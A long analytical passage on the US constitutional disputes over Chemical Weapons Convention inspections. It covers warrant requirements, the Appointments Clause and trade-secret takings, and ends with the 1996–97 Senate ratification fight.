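### Koplow and Tanzman in 1988

Two law review articles took up the broader question soon after the INF Treaty. In the first, *Arms Control Inspection*, David Koplow of Georgetown University (1988) sorted possible verification measures by what the Fourth Amendment would require. He found that many were lawful as they stood, some would need a warrant of some kind, and others could not be carried out in the United States at all. He urged American negotiators to let the amendment shape their proposals from the start.

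Koplow reasoned that the federal government has no Fourth Amendment rights against itself, so it may open its own facilities, records and weapons to foreign inspectors. At private sites, he argued, foreign inspectors accompanied or assisted by American officials "would stand precisely in the shoes of United States officials" and would need a warrant wherever a federal agency would need one. A treaty therefore cannot guarantee a search that no American judge could authorize.

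Observation from the air is easier to justify. In *Dow Chemical Co. v. United States* (1986), the Supreme Court held that the Environmental Protection Agency had not conducted a search when it observed a chemical plant from aircraft. But the Court also said the company had a reasonable expectation of privacy inside its covered buildings, where a treaty inspector would most want to look. *Back to the Future and Up to the Sky* (Koplow, 1991) examines a proposed treaty to allow observation flights and concludes that such flights could be constitutional, but only with certain limits.

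In the other 1988 article, Tanzman, a lawyer at Argonne National Laboratory, defended warrantless inspections. Carnahan, discussing the article, identifies two possible grounds. The first was a foreign affairs exception to the Fourth Amendment. Before 1978, most courts that considered the question had let the President order electronic surveillance for foreign intelligence without a warrant. If the government could listen to private conversations to protect the country from foreign threats, an open inspection under a treaty might seem easier to defend.

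Carnahan rejected the comparison. The surveillance rulings usually rested on the view that foreign governments and their agents have no constitutional rights. That reasoning does not apply to an American chemical company. He also thought that *Reid v. Covert* should have ended the idea that foreign policy could excuse a constitutional violation. Carnahan's position is stronger, especially since the Supreme Court had never approved even the surveillance exception.

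The other ground was the exception for closely regulated industries. Commentators disagreed about whether the chemical industry already qualified, and Carnahan contrasted Tanzman's treatment of the question with Connolly's. He also cited both for suggestions that contractors consent to inspections in advance and that Congress limit the power of federal courts to hear challenges to them. Such a limit might let an inspection proceed, but it would not make an unreasonable search lawful.

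By 1992 Tanzman and his co-authors took a narrower position. They conceded that existing federal law did not regulate chemical plants closely enough, and cited a New Mexico appeals court that had refused to allow a warrantless inspection of a chemical company. Congress would have to create a new system that could meet the *Burger* test. The draft treaty was also an obstacle because it did not say how often routine inspections would occur.

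In *V-1 Oil Co. v. Wyoming* (1990), a federal appeals court held that gasoline stations were closely regulated, but still struck down warrantless inspections of them because owners had no assurance that visits would be regular. Tanzman's group therefore wanted the treaty to fix the frequency and scope of routine inspections. They found challenge inspections "especially troublesome" because these are based on suspicion, and the Fourth Amendment gives more protection against such searches. Kellman and Tanzman returned to the constitutional questions in a 1994 paper.

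### Whether the inspectors act for the United States

Carnahan challenged an assumption shared by Koplow and by Tanzman's group. He argued that the Fourth Amendment restrains the United States government, not foreign governments or international organizations, and that agreeing to their inspections by treaty does not make those inspections American. American courts had allowed the government to extradite citizens to countries whose trials would not meet American standards. They had also admitted evidence from searches by foreign police, even when American agents had supplied the tip or were present.

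Those search cases had exceptions for conduct that shocks the conscience and for searches in which foreign police acted as agents or partners of American officials. Carnahan thought an arms inspection was further from a partnership than ordinary police cooperation, since the inspected country hopes the team will find nothing. He would apply the amendment only if the United States had instigated the inspection or turned it into a federal search.

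The argument has a serious weakness, because the search cases concerned police acting in their own countries, whereas treaty inspectors would enter property on American soil. If an owner refused, the treaty would oblige the American government to compel entry, and Tanzman's group could hardly imagine stronger evidence that the government was responsible for the search. The group knew of no American decision suggesting that foreign officials could search Americans inside the United States without being bound by the Constitution.

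Carnahan did not want to rely on his theory alone. He proposed that a federal magistrate issue an administrative warrant after a senior official certified that the treaty authorized the inspection, that a foreign government or international organization had requested it, and that the United States had not instigated it. American officials would have to limit their role to making sure the visit was efficient and lawful, and could not, for example, suggest further rooms to search.

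Carnahan called the treaty organization's choice of a site "the ultimate neutral source" because the people choosing were outside the American government. The argument is plausible for a routine inspection if the organization follows a regular selection plan, but much less convincing for a challenge inspection, which a rival government may demand because it suspects a particular site.

### From "anytime, anywhere" to limited access

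The United States had first asked for very broad challenge inspections. In April 1984 Vice President George Bush presented an American plan for a chemical weapons ban to the Conference on Disarmament, the negotiating body in Geneva. The plan's approach to inspections became known as "anytime, anywhere". An undated article in the U.S. Army's *Chem Inspection* maintained that this label exaggerated the original intent. The draft had referred to unimpeded access to government-controlled places. Under that wording, many private American factories would have escaped inspection, while the Soviet Union would have had to open far more sites because its government owned the country's industry.

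American officials began to reconsider what the proposal would mean at home. In May 1991, The Christian Science Monitor's *International Chemical-Arms Ban Draws Closer* reported signs that Washington was moving toward a British idea called managed access, under which the inspected country could cover sensitive equipment or limit inspectors to randomly chosen parts of a building.

In July 1991 the United States proposed new limits on chemical arms inspections, with Britain, Japan and Australia as co-sponsors. A country could negotiate for up to six and a half days before it had to comply. The Christian Science Monitor's *US Stance on Inspections Roils Chemical-Arms Talks* reported that a country could also refuse access inside a suspected site, but would still have to make "every reasonable effort" to address the suspicion. The main reason for the limits was military secrecy. The Deseret News'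 *U.S. eases treaty demand for open and immediate chemical arms inspections* described fears that other governments would demand inspections to spy on plants developing stealth aircraft.

The new position also eased the constitutional problem at undeclared sites. According to Stockton, it would have let a country refuse a challenge inspection of such a site if the inspection conflicted with its "legal obligations". An American judge could then have denied a warrant without putting the United States in breach of the treaty. The position offered no such protection at declared sites, where denying a warrant could have caused a breach. Tanzman's group suggested extending the right of refusal to those sites.

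### The clause on constitutional obligations

The final text of 1993 requires a member to give a challenge team access to the site without delay, but allows the member to protect sensitive installations and confidential information unrelated to the Convention. The Verification Annex, which contains the treaty's detailed rules for inspections, also lets a member take into account its constitutional obligations, but only those "with regard to proprietary rights or searches and seizures" (Part X).

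These words are narrower than "legal obligations", which could include any ordinary statute. A government could pass a secrecy law to keep inspectors out, but changing a constitution is usually harder. Every member can still use the clause, including one with a secret weapons program, so members may not use it to conceal a violation.

Yoo doubted that the clause was clear, but thought it appeared to let a country seek changes to a challenge inspection because its law requires a warrant or because the owner may have a claim for taken property. A duty to grant access while taking constitutional limits "into account" could mean that the country may refuse entry altogether when its courts forbid it, or that it must answer the accusation another way, such as by offering records or access to part of the site.

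The reference to property rights is easier to apply in the United States. The Fifth Amendment generally lets the government take private property for public use if it pays fair compensation. Carnahan pointed out that as long as owners could sue for compensation for lost trade secrets, their claims would not stop the United States from carrying out the treaty. The limits on searches are harder to reconcile with the Convention, because paying the owner afterward does not make an unreasonable search lawful.

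The bar on concealment adds to the difficulty. An American judge might deny a warrant because the accusing government had offered too little evidence, without knowing whether the building held chemical weapons. The United States could then cite the clause in good faith, and the accuser could still claim that it was hiding a violation. The other members would have trouble telling who was right without access to the building.

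## The constitutional dispute over the Convention, 1991 to 1998

On May 8, 1996, the Senate received S. 1732, a bill to carry out the Convention inside the United States. The bill let federal officials ask a judge for a warrant before an inspection but did not require them to. John Yoo and Roger Pilon told a Senate subcommittee on the Constitution that the inspections would be unconstitutional. A shortened version of Yoo's testimony appears in the Federalist Society's *The Chemical Weapons Treaty is Unconstitutional* (1997). Yoo, Ronald Rotunda, and Hersey and Ventura published longer criticisms in 1998, when Congress had still not passed an implementing law.

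The critics relied on the Fourth Amendment, the Appointments Clause (which governs who may hold federal power), and the Fifth Amendment's requirement that the government pay for private property it takes.

### Chemical plants and the *Burger* test

To inspect a plant without a warrant or the owner's consent, officials need an exception to the warrant rule. The most promising one for chemical plants was for closely regulated industries. Yoo split the *Burger* criteria for this exception into five parts and tested the Convention against them. According to Pilon, Yoo found that inspections of private chemical plants in every class appeared to fail three of the five. Yoo still called it "unclear" how the Supreme Court would rule, and Pilon acknowledged that the justices might defer to the other branches on a matter of foreign policy.

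The government could easily show a substantial interest in banning chemical weapons, but it would have more trouble showing that it needs to inspect without a warrant. Surprise was important in the junkyard and mine cases. But the Technical Secretariat announces its routine visits, so the owner already has warning and the government has time to seek a warrant.

Yoo also thought the treaty offered no adequate substitute for a warrant. Mine owners could expect regular inspections, but most chemical plants would have little chance of being inspected in any given year. Yoo added that the Secretariat chose some sites at random, did not have to explain its choices, and followed no criteria that an American court could enforce. Random selection would help the government get an administrative warrant, because it shows that nobody singled out the owner, but it weakens the government's claim to the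 exception, which assumes that owners expect inspectors.

Rotunda compared the Convention with the mine safety law that the Court upheld in *Dewey*. He noted that a chemical plant could move in and out of the inspection system as its output changed, which made inspections less predictable. He also thought the Convention set no limits comparable to the mine law's published standards. He overstated this contrast, because H.R. 1590, a 1997 House bill to implement the Convention, confined inspectors to matters related to the Convention and required them to come at reasonable times.

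Rotunda's best point was that H.R. 1590 made it illegal to refuse an inspection. A mine owner, by contrast, could turn an inspector away, and the government then had to sue and persuade a judge at a hearing where the owner could respond. This gave the owner more protection than a warrant, which a judge can issue without hearing from the owner.

The government would also have to show that chemical manufacturing was a closely regulated industry. Rotunda thought the Supreme Court had ruled this out in *Dow Chemical* when it recognized the company's privacy inside its buildings. He read too much into a case about aerial observation, and Carnahan treated the Court's remark as a strong hint rather than a ruling. But Rotunda was right that the treaty reached well beyond companies with a history of close supervision. Makers of soap and bleach handle chemicals with possible military uses, and the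 government has never supervised them as it does gun dealers.

### The case for the exception

Barry Kellman, a law professor, and Edward Tanzman defended the inspections in a 1994 paper for the Lawyers Alliance for World Security. According to Pilon, Tanzman offered the exception for closely regulated industries as one way to justify warrantless inspections.

Two years earlier Tanzman had conceded that existing law did not regulate chemical plants closely enough. The Convention's annual reports and detailed inspection rules would change that, at least for declared sites. The argument is therefore reasonable for the few plants that handle the most dangerous chemicals and can expect regular visits, but much weaker for the thousands of ordinary organic chemical plants.

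Kellman also expected courts to tolerate more intrusive inspections because their main purpose was to verify that nobody was making weapons, not to punish violators. Pilon replied that an intrusive search without a warrant violates a person's rights whether or not a prosecution follows. The case law favors Pilon, since the Court had rejected similar reasoning in *Camara*. Rotunda also noted that the treaty obliges its members to make violations a crime, so an inspector's findings could well lead to a prosecution.

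Pilon did not want Congress to use the exception even if the Convention passed the *Burger* test. He called it "pernicious to the core" because it let agencies write rules for their own inspections and then cite those rules as a reason not to get a warrant. He also argued that if Congress added enough safeguards to satisfy the Constitution, inspections under the treaty would no longer catch violators, and if it did not, Americans would lose their rights. This dilemma is less severe for routine inspections than he suggested, since a judge who applies the administrative standard should rarely have reason to refuse a warrant.

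Rotunda attacked two other defenses. Thomas Connolly had argued in 1988 that the President's national security powers could support intrusive inspections of commercial sites. Rotunda answered, much as Carnahan had, that inspectors would search the property of Americans in the United States, not of foreign agents. The second defense was that government contractors could waive their Fourth Amendment rights in their contracts. Against this, Rotunda cited *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), which bars Congress from using federal money to induce states to act unconstitutionally. He asked why the government could not also buy waivers of free speech or jury trial if it could buy a waiver of the Fourth Amendment.

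*Dole* does not settle the matter, because it concerned grants to states, and a company that agrees to an inspection is waiving its own right, not violating someone else's. The Court had accepted such an agreement in *Zap*. Congress nevertheless took Rotunda's side in section 102 of the Implementation Act, which forbids the government, for any purpose related to the Convention, to make a contract or benefit conditional on a waiver of constitutional rights. This ruled out, for chemical inspections, the approach that had probably opened American missile plants to Soviet inspectors.

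### Why challenge inspections were harder to justify

A challenge inspection begins with an accusation about a particular site, so officials would ordinarily need a criminal warrant. Hersey and Ventura doubted that officials could get one. Under *Illinois v. Gates* (1983), a judge who receives a tip must consider all the circumstances, including the informant's reliability and how the informant learned the facts. A country demanding a challenge inspection has to identify the site, describe the suspected violation and supply the appropriate information behind its suspicion. But it does not have to reveal its source, and probably would not if the source were a spy. An American judge would then have little basis for assessing the tip. The accusing country also does not have to say which part of the site it suspects, which makes it hard to write a sufficiently specific warrant.

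Hersey and Ventura went too far when they said that written allegations based on conjecture would be enough to demand an inspection, since the treaty asks for supporting information. The accuser might sometimes supply convincing photographs or shipping records. American officials would also have some time to gather their own evidence, because the United States has up to 108 hours after the team arrives to let it inside the site. Still, the treaty does not guarantee that the evidence will amount to probable cause.

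The Clinton administration hoped to use the looser administrative standard. John Holum, who directed the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, explained in a May 1994 letter to the Senate majority leader that officials could obtain warrants on "administrative probable cause". Hersey and Ventura gave four reasons why judges should refuse:

- Most homes and businesses have no connection with chemical weapons, so their occupants have a strong claim to privacy.
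- Inspectors would probably find nothing, because people can easily move and hide chemical weapons.
- Inspectors could take samples and examine documents and computer files, which is far more intrusive than the housing inspection in *Camara*.
- Officials would be inspecting a single site that another government had picked out, and would have no general plan to show the judge.

The last reason is the most persuasive, because the *Camara* standard depends on a neutral plan. When a government singles out one building on suspicion, it does what the police do when they investigate a crime. The argument about the low chance of finding weapons is weaker, because inspectors following a neutral plan need not expect a violation at any particular site.

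The warrant exception for closely regulated industries would not help either. Hersey and Ventura read *Dewey* as requiring Congress to aim its rules at a single industry, but a challenge inspection can take place at any address in the country. Carnahan had reached the same conclusion from *Barlow's*. Congress could perhaps regulate chemical makers closely enough to inspect them without warrants, but it could not make every home and business part of a closely regulated industry.

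The remaining option was to invoke the treaty's clause on constitutional obligations. Hersey and Ventura called this politically disastrous because other governments would assume that the United States was hiding something. If Iran refused an inspection to protect a factory owner's rights, they wrote, Americans would suspect a cover-up, and Iran could draw the same conclusion about an American refusal. They credited a similar argument to David Gray, who examined the Convention under the Fourth Amendment in "Then the Dogs Died", a 1994 article in the *Columbia Law Review*. Gray reasoned that the United States could not rely on the clause at home while expecting full access abroad.

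Hersey and Ventura analyzed only challenge inspections. They assumed that routine inspections would mostly involve government facilities or businesses with close ties to the government. That assumption is hard to reconcile with the estimate of at least 10,000 ordinary organic chemical plants.

### The ban on injunctions

A company facing an inspection might ask a federal court for an injunction to stop the inspection. The judge might halt the inspection while considering the case, and the treaty's deadline could pass even if the company eventually lost. Holum acknowledged that such delays could put the United States in breach of the treaty.

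The first version of S. 610, which the Senate received in April 1997, therefore barred courts from issuing any order that would limit an inspection. It also told judges to issue a warrant promptly if officials swore to four things:

1. The treaty was in force for the United States.
2. The site was subject to the type of inspection that officials wanted.
3. Officials had followed the procedures of the treaty and the statute.
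4. The inspection would be reasonable and stay within the authorized scope and duration.

None of these required evidence that the site contained chemical weapons. An owner who refused entry could face a civil fine of up to $50,000 a day.

Kellman and Tanzman had recommended a ban on injunctions in 1994. Rotunda quotes their proposal that victims of unconstitutional searches should seek compensation afterward, and that the government should consent to such suits under the Federal Tort Claims Act. According to Pilon, Tanzman's precedents came from income tax cases. Taxpayers usually cannot stop the government from collecting a disputed tax, but they can pay it and sue for a refund.

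Pilon asked whether the government could also suppress speech or religious worship as long as it paid compensation. Rotunda argued that money can remedy a taking of property but not an unreasonable search, which only an injunction can prevent. Hersey and Ventura considered three precedents for limiting the courts' power: the Norris-LaGuardia Act, which restricts injunctions in labor disputes; *Yakus v. United States*, on wartime price controls; and *Battaglia v. General Motors*, on wage claims. They concluded that none justified the ban.

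The comparison with taxes is poor, since a refund returns what the taxpayer lost and damages do not restore privacy. But critics who treated an injunction as indispensable also overstated their case. When police search a house under an ordinary warrant, the occupant usually learns of the search when the police arrive and can go to court only afterward. A judge who is free to refuse the warrant protects the occupant beforehand. The first version of S. 610 would have weakened this protection as well, because it required the judge to issue the warrant if the paperwork was in order. This would have left an owner without an independent decision before the search or a court that could stop it.

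The Implementation Act of 1998 dropped the ban on injunctions, and section 503 expressly lets anyone subject to a search under the Act sue over its constitutionality. In the year of enactment and the next two years, district courts had to hear these suits ahead of almost all other civil cases. Congress kept the idea of suing for damages, but as an addition to the courts' other powers.

### Yoo's argument from the Appointments Clause

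Yoo thought the way the international inspectors would be chosen was a deeper problem than the missing warrant. Under the Appointments Clause in Article II, the President nominates the officers of the United States and the Senate confirms them. Congress may let the President, the courts or the heads of departments appoint "inferior officers", who work under someone more senior. The inspectors would go through none of these procedures.

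The leading case is *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), on the commission that enforces federal election law. Congressional leaders had chosen four of its six voting members. The Court held this unconstitutional because anyone "exercising significant authority pursuant to the laws of the United States" is an officer and must be appointed as the Appointments Clause requires. In later cases the justices applied the clause to special judges of the Tax Court and to military judges. They explained that it prevents one branch from seizing the power of appointment and keeps appointees accountable to elected officials.

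Yoo drew three questions from these cases. Does the person administer or enforce federal law? Is the authority significant? If so, has the person received a constitutional appointment? He argued that the Technical Secretariat used federal authority when it chose American sites, and that its inspectors did so when they read records, questioned employees, ran tests and decided what to examine. Without federal law, they would have no more right to enter a plant than any stranger. If they found a violation, the owner could face criminal penalties.

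The President could not dismiss these inspectors or give them orders, and Congress could not restrain them by cutting their budget. If they abused their power, Yoo told the subcommittee in testimony printed by the Federalist Society, voters could respond only by having the United States leave the treaty. He compared the inspectors to the royal officials Britain sent to the colonies. He also cited the rule that Congress may not hand over its powers without meaningful standards. The Court had last struck down laws on that ground in the 1930s, and some of those laws let private industry groups write binding rules. Yoo reasoned that giving power to people outside the government was worse than giving it to a federal agency.

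Pilon considered this Yoo's main contribution to the debate. He added an argument from the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states and the people the powers the Constitution does not give to the federal government. He said the people had never authorized Congress to pass its powers on to foreign officials.

### Remedies for the appointments problem

Yoo offered Congress several ways to fix the problem. American officials could carry out the search, handling the samples and interviewing the staff while the international team watched and advised. Or the President or the Secretary of Commerce could appoint the inspectors as officers of the United States. The inspectors would not have to be citizens, but any who also held a post in a foreign government would need Congress's permission.

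Both remedies would damage the treaty. If American officials inspected plants in the United States, other governments could demand the same arrangement, and a country suspected of cheating would collect the samples from its own plants. Making the inspectors American officers would compromise their neutrality. Carnahan noted that the draft treaty barred members of the Secretariat from taking instructions from any government, but the purpose of appointing them as American officers would be to make them answerable to the United States government.

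Yoo proposed that a federal judge approve the choice of site for each inspection by issuing a warrant. If Congress decided that warrants were unnecessary, the Secretary of Commerce could review each demand instead. Either official needed the power to refuse, because otherwise the Secretariat would still be making the decision. These proposals fit the treaty better because they would leave the inspection itself to international inspectors, while requiring an accountable American official to approve the Secretariat's demand before they could enter a facility.

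In his 1998 article, Yoo added two options. The Secretariat could sign a voluntary agreement with every plant open to inspection, so that its authority came from a contract rather than federal law. He admitted this would not work for challenge inspections, which may target someone who has not signed an agreement. Alternatively, Congress could let inspectors search under federal law but forbid prosecutors to use the findings against the owner. The United States could still use the evidence to show that someone had broken the treaty. Yoo thought this would separate the inspections from law enforcement, which he regarded as a core function of the federal government. The drawback is that a company caught making nerve agent might escape punishment, even though the treaty requires its members to make producing it a crime.

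### Whether the inspectors are officers

The Office of Legal Counsel responded to Yoo that the Appointments Clause applies only to people who already hold a position in the federal government, citing three nineteenth-century cases. It concluded that international inspectors need no appointment because they hold no such position. Yoo replied that this reading would let Congress evade the clause at will. Congress could have given the election commission's powers to Common Cause, a private advocacy group, or let the American Bar Association run courts-martial. He added that the officials in two of the three cases had little independent authority.

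Carnahan had argued in 1991 that the Fourth Amendment did not cover the inspections because the inspectors worked for a treaty body. The same premise supports a broader reply to Yoo, that the inspectors exercise the treaty organization's authority and not federal authority. Yoo's best response was that the organization had no power of its own to compel an American owner to admit inspectors.

Each side is partly right. The inspectors take their instructions from The Hague, but the power to force an entry comes from Congress. Yoo's objection is strongest against a bill like S. 1732, which gave the international team a direct legal right to enter. It is much weaker if federal officials apply for the warrant and carry it out, and a judge sets its limits. The inspectors then look more like outside experts accompanying a lawful search, although they still decide much of what happens inside.

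The Supreme Court's later decision in *Lucia v. SEC* (2018) strengthens Yoo's argument and the government's best reply equally. The Court held that the judges who hear cases inside the Securities and Exchange Commission are officers because they take testimony, rule on evidence and can punish misconduct at hearings. This supports Yoo's broad view of significant authority. But the Court also required an officer to hold a "continuing" position established by law, a requirement it took from *United States v. Germaine* (1879), one of the cases on which the Office of Legal Counsel had relied. An inspector who comes from The Hague for at most a few days holds a continuing job, but the job is with the treaty organization.

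*United States v. Arthrex* (2021) is more helpful to Yoo. It concerned patent judges whom the Secretary of Commerce had appointed and whose rulings no superior in the executive branch could review. The Court held that officials without Senate confirmation could not have such unreviewable power, and it fixed the problem by letting the Senate-confirmed head of the patent office review their decisions. This reasoning closely matches Yoo's concern about accountability and his proposal that a senior American official review the Secretariat's demands. But the patent judges were undoubtedly federal officials, so the decision bears on how much supervision officers need and does not show that international inspectors are officers. Yoo's claim therefore remains plausible but unproven.

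### When a lost trade secret is a taking

The chemical industry's trade association worried about the loss of trade secrets, which could put a small company out of business. A trade secret can be a formula, a process or the layout of a plant, and inspectors may learn it simply by doing their job.

In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency health and safety data in order to sell pesticides. The Court asked what the company could reasonably have expected when it submitted the data. From 1972 to 1978, the law guaranteed confidentiality for trade secrets, so the government could owe compensation if it disclosed data submitted in those years or used them to help a competitor. The Court found no taking of data submitted when the law gave no such guarantee.

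By this reasoning, an inspector does not take a trade secret merely by seeing it. A taking occurs only if the owner kept the information secret, had good reason to expect that the inspectors would too, and lost the information's value because someone disclosed or exploited it. The treaty's confidentiality rules help meet the second requirement. A 1989 draft that Carnahan discussed set four levels of secrecy and barred inspectors from removing the most sensitive material, such as blueprints, from the plant.

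It was less clear that the United States would have to pay. An owner could argue that the government took the secret by ratifying the treaty, by passing a law that opened the plant, or by helping with the inspection. Carnahan thought the government might persuasively answer that the inspector or the organization had taken the secret, and that the government had expected both to obey the confidentiality rules. Rotunda argued instead that a government that sets up the legal system for letting inspectors in is responsible for any secrets they take. Rotunda had the better argument on fairness, because an owner cannot choose the inspectors or keep them out. But *Monsanto* did not decide the point, since the agency in that case was part of the federal government.

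The owner would have few other legal remedies. Inspectors would have immunity for their official acts, and Yoo pointed out that the Federal Tort Claims Act covers only federal employees. Carnahan thought a suit against the treaty organization might be possible, but that it would embarrass the government and be hard to win. A company might learn that its process had been stolen only when a foreign factory was found using it months later, and would then have to prove how the factory got it.

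Carnahan therefore urged Congress to create a simple claims process. The government would pay the company and then seek the money from the organization, much as a federal agency that insures foreign investments takes over the claims it has paid. He also suggested following a NATO arrangement for damage caused by visiting troops, under which the host country pays its own citizens and recovers 75 percent from the country that sent the troops. Sharing the cost would give all the treaty's members a reason to enforce the confidentiality rules. Rotunda wanted the United States to bear the consequences if an inspector ignored an American subpoena.

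Congress adopted much of this approach in section 103 of the Implementation Act. The section lets owners bring claims against the United States for takings by the organization's inspectors, so the government cannot argue that it was not the taker. If an owner presents enough initial evidence that an inspection led to the loss of confidential business information, the government bears the burden of disproving the claim.

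Rotunda also argued that forcing an owner to admit inspectors is itself a taking, even if they steal nothing. He relied on *Loretto v. Teleprompter* (1982), in which the Court required compensation for a small cable television installation on an apartment building. An inspection is different because the inspectors leave, though in *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021) the Court still found a taking where California let union organizers visit farms for limited periods. But it added that a government search that complies with the Fourth Amendment and state law takes no property right from the owner. A valid warrant would therefore probably defeat a claim based on the entry alone.

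### What a warrant requirement solves

By May 1997 the critics had won much of their argument about routine inspections. The version of S. 610 the Senate passed that month required officials to ask for consent and, if the owner refused, to get an administrative warrant. This meets the Fourth Amendment objection to routine visits as long as the judge can examine how the Secretariat chose the site and can refuse the warrant. Rotunda went further, arguing that inspectors should have to show probable cause for every search under the Convention, a standard the Supreme Court had rejected for routine inspections in both *Camara* and *Barlow's*.

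A warrant also answers most of Yoo's objection to letting the Secretariat choose the sites, because an American judge makes the final decision. A warrant only partly answers his objection to what inspectors do once inside. It can limit the rooms and records they examine, but they still use their own judgment on the spot, and no American official can dismiss them.

A dishonest inspector can sell trade secrets seen during a lawful search, even one approved by a careful judge, so companies need a separate remedy. Compensation addresses the loss, though a company may still struggle to prove that the loss occurred.

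Challenge inspections remain the hardest case. The Senate required criminal warrants for them in Condition 28 of its consent to the treaty. This requirement protects owners against searches based on weak accusations, but it does not help the government find better evidence.

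## The Senate ratification fight, 1996 to 1997

President Clinton sent the Convention to the Senate in November 1993 and asked for its consent in 1994. The Foreign Relations Committee held nine hearings that year, but the full Senate, which Clinton's party controlled, did not vote. Republicans then won control of the Senate, and Jesse Helms of North Carolina, who opposed the treaty, became committee chairman. A chairman has great influence over which treaties his committee considers, so supporters had to find other ways to force a vote.

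### Committee approval and the cancelled vote

Trent Lott of Mississippi, the Republican majority leader, recounted the fight in a speech printed in the Congressional Record (1997). In late 1995 Democrats filibustered a State Department bill until they won a promise that Helms's committee would send the Convention to the full Senate by April 30, 1996. Another filibuster in June 1996, soon after Lott became leader, led to a promise of a floor vote by mid-September.

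On April 25, 1996, the committee voted 12 to 6 to adopt a resolution of ratification, the document that states the Senate's consent and any conditions. Claiborne Pell of Rhode Island, the committee's senior Democrat, had written this version with Richard Lugar, an Indiana Republican. Senator Paul Wellstone, a Minnesota Democrat, recalled the vote to send the treaty to the floor as 13 to 5. Helms then had to submit a favorable report on a treaty he opposed. The Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *Senate Executive Report 104-33* (1996) recommended consent with seven conditions and eleven declarations. It appeared on September 11, days before the deadline for the floor vote.

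By then the treaty was in trouble. On September 6 Lott had asked the White House to declassify intelligence judgments about the Convention. The White House released several on September 10, including a 1993 estimate that called the agencies' ability to monitor compliance "severely limited". According to the estimate, a determined country could keep a small secret program despite challenge inspections by "using the delays and managed access rules allowed by the convention". The United States had sought such limits on inspections partly to protect its own secret sites, and opponents could now cite them as a reason to reject the treaty.

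On September 10, the Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on the Constitution held a hearing on the inspections. Yoo and Pilon argued that the inspections were unconstitutional, and the Justice Department defended them.

The next day Bob Dole, the Republican candidate for president and Lott's predecessor as majority leader, expressed reservations, which Pell described in the Congressional Record's *Deferral of Action on Chemical Weapons Convention* (1996). Dole wanted high confidence that American intelligence would detect violations, and he wanted the treaty to include Iraq, Iran, Syria, Libya and North Korea. Pell expected Republicans to offer amendments making both demands preconditions for ratification. Pell argued that no director of central intelligence could promise high confidence, because people can make chemical weapons in small spaces with simple equipment. He also thought that waiting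 for hostile governments to join would give them power over the United States.

On September 12 Secretary of State Warren Christopher called Lott and asked him to cancel the vote, and Lott agreed. Lott believed the Senate would probably have rejected the treaty, and he would have voted against it himself. Neither of the demands that Pell attributed to Dole concerned searches of American plants, so the constitutional objection was at most one of several reasons for the expected defeat.

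### Helms's hold on the treaty

When that Congress ended, the Convention went back to Helms's committee. Helms had already spent more than a year questioning whether Russia would destroy its chemical weapons. In October 1995 he wrote to Clinton about the arrest of a Russian general who had helped negotiate the treaty. The Russian authorities accused the general of selling military chemicals to buyers in the Middle East. Helms said it would be unfair to the safety of Americans to move the treaty out of committee until the administration answered his concerns.

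In 1997 Republican leaders also linked the treaty to unrelated matters. Lott wrote to Clinton in January that it would be very hard to consider the Convention unless the administration first addressed disputes over three other arms control agreements. On March 18 he added that Helms was unlikely to take the next steps without a plan to reorganize the foreign affairs agencies.

The administration gave way on much of this. It agreed to submit two of the three agreements to the Senate, and a week before the floor vote Clinton agreed to abolish the U.S. Information Agency and Holum's Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. Lott denied any trade and called the linkage "a simple statement of reality", but his March letter made plain that the treaty would not move until Helms was satisfied.

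### The April 29 deadline

The Convention was to enter into force 180 days after the 65th country ratified it. Sixty-one countries had done so by early September 1996, and the total reached 65 at the end of October. The treaty would therefore take effect on April 29, 1997, whether or not the United States ratified it.

Wellstone said that if the United States missed the date, it would have no seat on the treaty organization's Executive Council for at least a year, while the council was settling detailed procedures. The organization would not hire Americans as inspectors. American companies would immediately need extra certificates to export certain chemicals to member countries, and after three years they would face a ban on trade in some of those chemicals.

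Jon Kyl of Arizona, who led the opposition with Helms, rejected the deadline. He said the United States should wait to join until the governments that posed a threat had joined, because only then would membership matter. But the deadline put opponents at a disadvantage. Delay in 1996 had kept the treaty in committee with little immediate consequence, while delay after April 29 would leave the United States outside a working organization. Seventy-four other countries had already ratified the treaty.

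The Foreign Relations Committee held more hearings in April. Joseph Biden of Delaware, who had succeeded Pell as its senior Democrat, called them among the best he had attended in 25 years. Ronald Lehman, an arms control negotiator under President Reagan, told the committee that the United States had to ratify the treaty to lead the effort against weapons of mass destruction. General Colin Powell told the Veterans' Affairs Committee that rejecting the treaty because hostile states had not joined would be like refusing to join NATO because Russia was not a member.

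Three former defense secretaries, Caspar Weinberger, Donald Rumsfeld and James Schlesinger, helped Helms make the case against the treaty. A fourth, Dick Cheney, wrote in a letter that it was likely to be "ineffective, unverifiable, and unenforceable". Helms's committee did not vote on the treaty again. Party leaders took it directly to the floor under an agreement to which every senator had to consent.

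### Foreign inspectors in the floor debate

Senator Kay Bailey Hutchison of Texas argued against foreign inspectors on April 24. She said that earlier arms control treaties had applied only to military contractors and installations, but that this one would expose thousands of ordinary companies to searches by international teams. She added that inspectors might take home trade secrets or learn how American forces defend themselves against chemical attack. She called the Fourth Amendment "a pillar of the Bill of Rights" and described the protections Helms had won as only a first step.

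Hutchison said the treaty would directly affect as many as 670 companies in Texas, few of them in the chemical industry. That would be a third of the roughly 2,000 firms that the Commerce Department expected to file reports nationwide, most of which would only have to file a simple form. Secretary of Commerce Mickey Kantor and the head of the Small Business Administration had said in a September 1996 letter that no producer of ordinary organic chemicals would face a routine inspection in the first three years, and that few were likely to face one later. They also predicted that most challenge inspections would be at military sites. Hutchison was right that the treaty reached beyond military contractors, but she gave an exaggerated impression of how many companies would ever be inspected.

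The two sides disagreed as widely about cost. Kyl said companies in Arizona had told him that the forms alone would cost them from $50,000 to more than $100,000 a year. Kantor estimated in his letter that a producer of ordinary organic chemicals would need a few hours to complete the form the first time and less in later years. Barbara Boxer, a California Democrat, put the cost for the whole industry at $250,000 to $2 million. Even her higher figure averages only $1,000 per firm across 2,000 firms. The Arizona companies may have expected much more detailed reports than most companies would have to file.

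The chemical industry's backing was supporters' best answer to claims that the treaty would harm business. In August 1996, 53 senior executives from companies including Dow, DuPont and Monsanto urged the Senate to approve it. The Chemical Manufacturers Association told Pell that its members had helped write the inspection procedures and had tested them in working plants. It expected only about 200 facilities to face detailed reporting and possible inspections. Even these, it noted, could negotiate how the visits would run and protect their trade secrets. The industry exported $60 billion a year, and the executives expected to lose hundreds of millions of dollars in sales if the United States stayed out.

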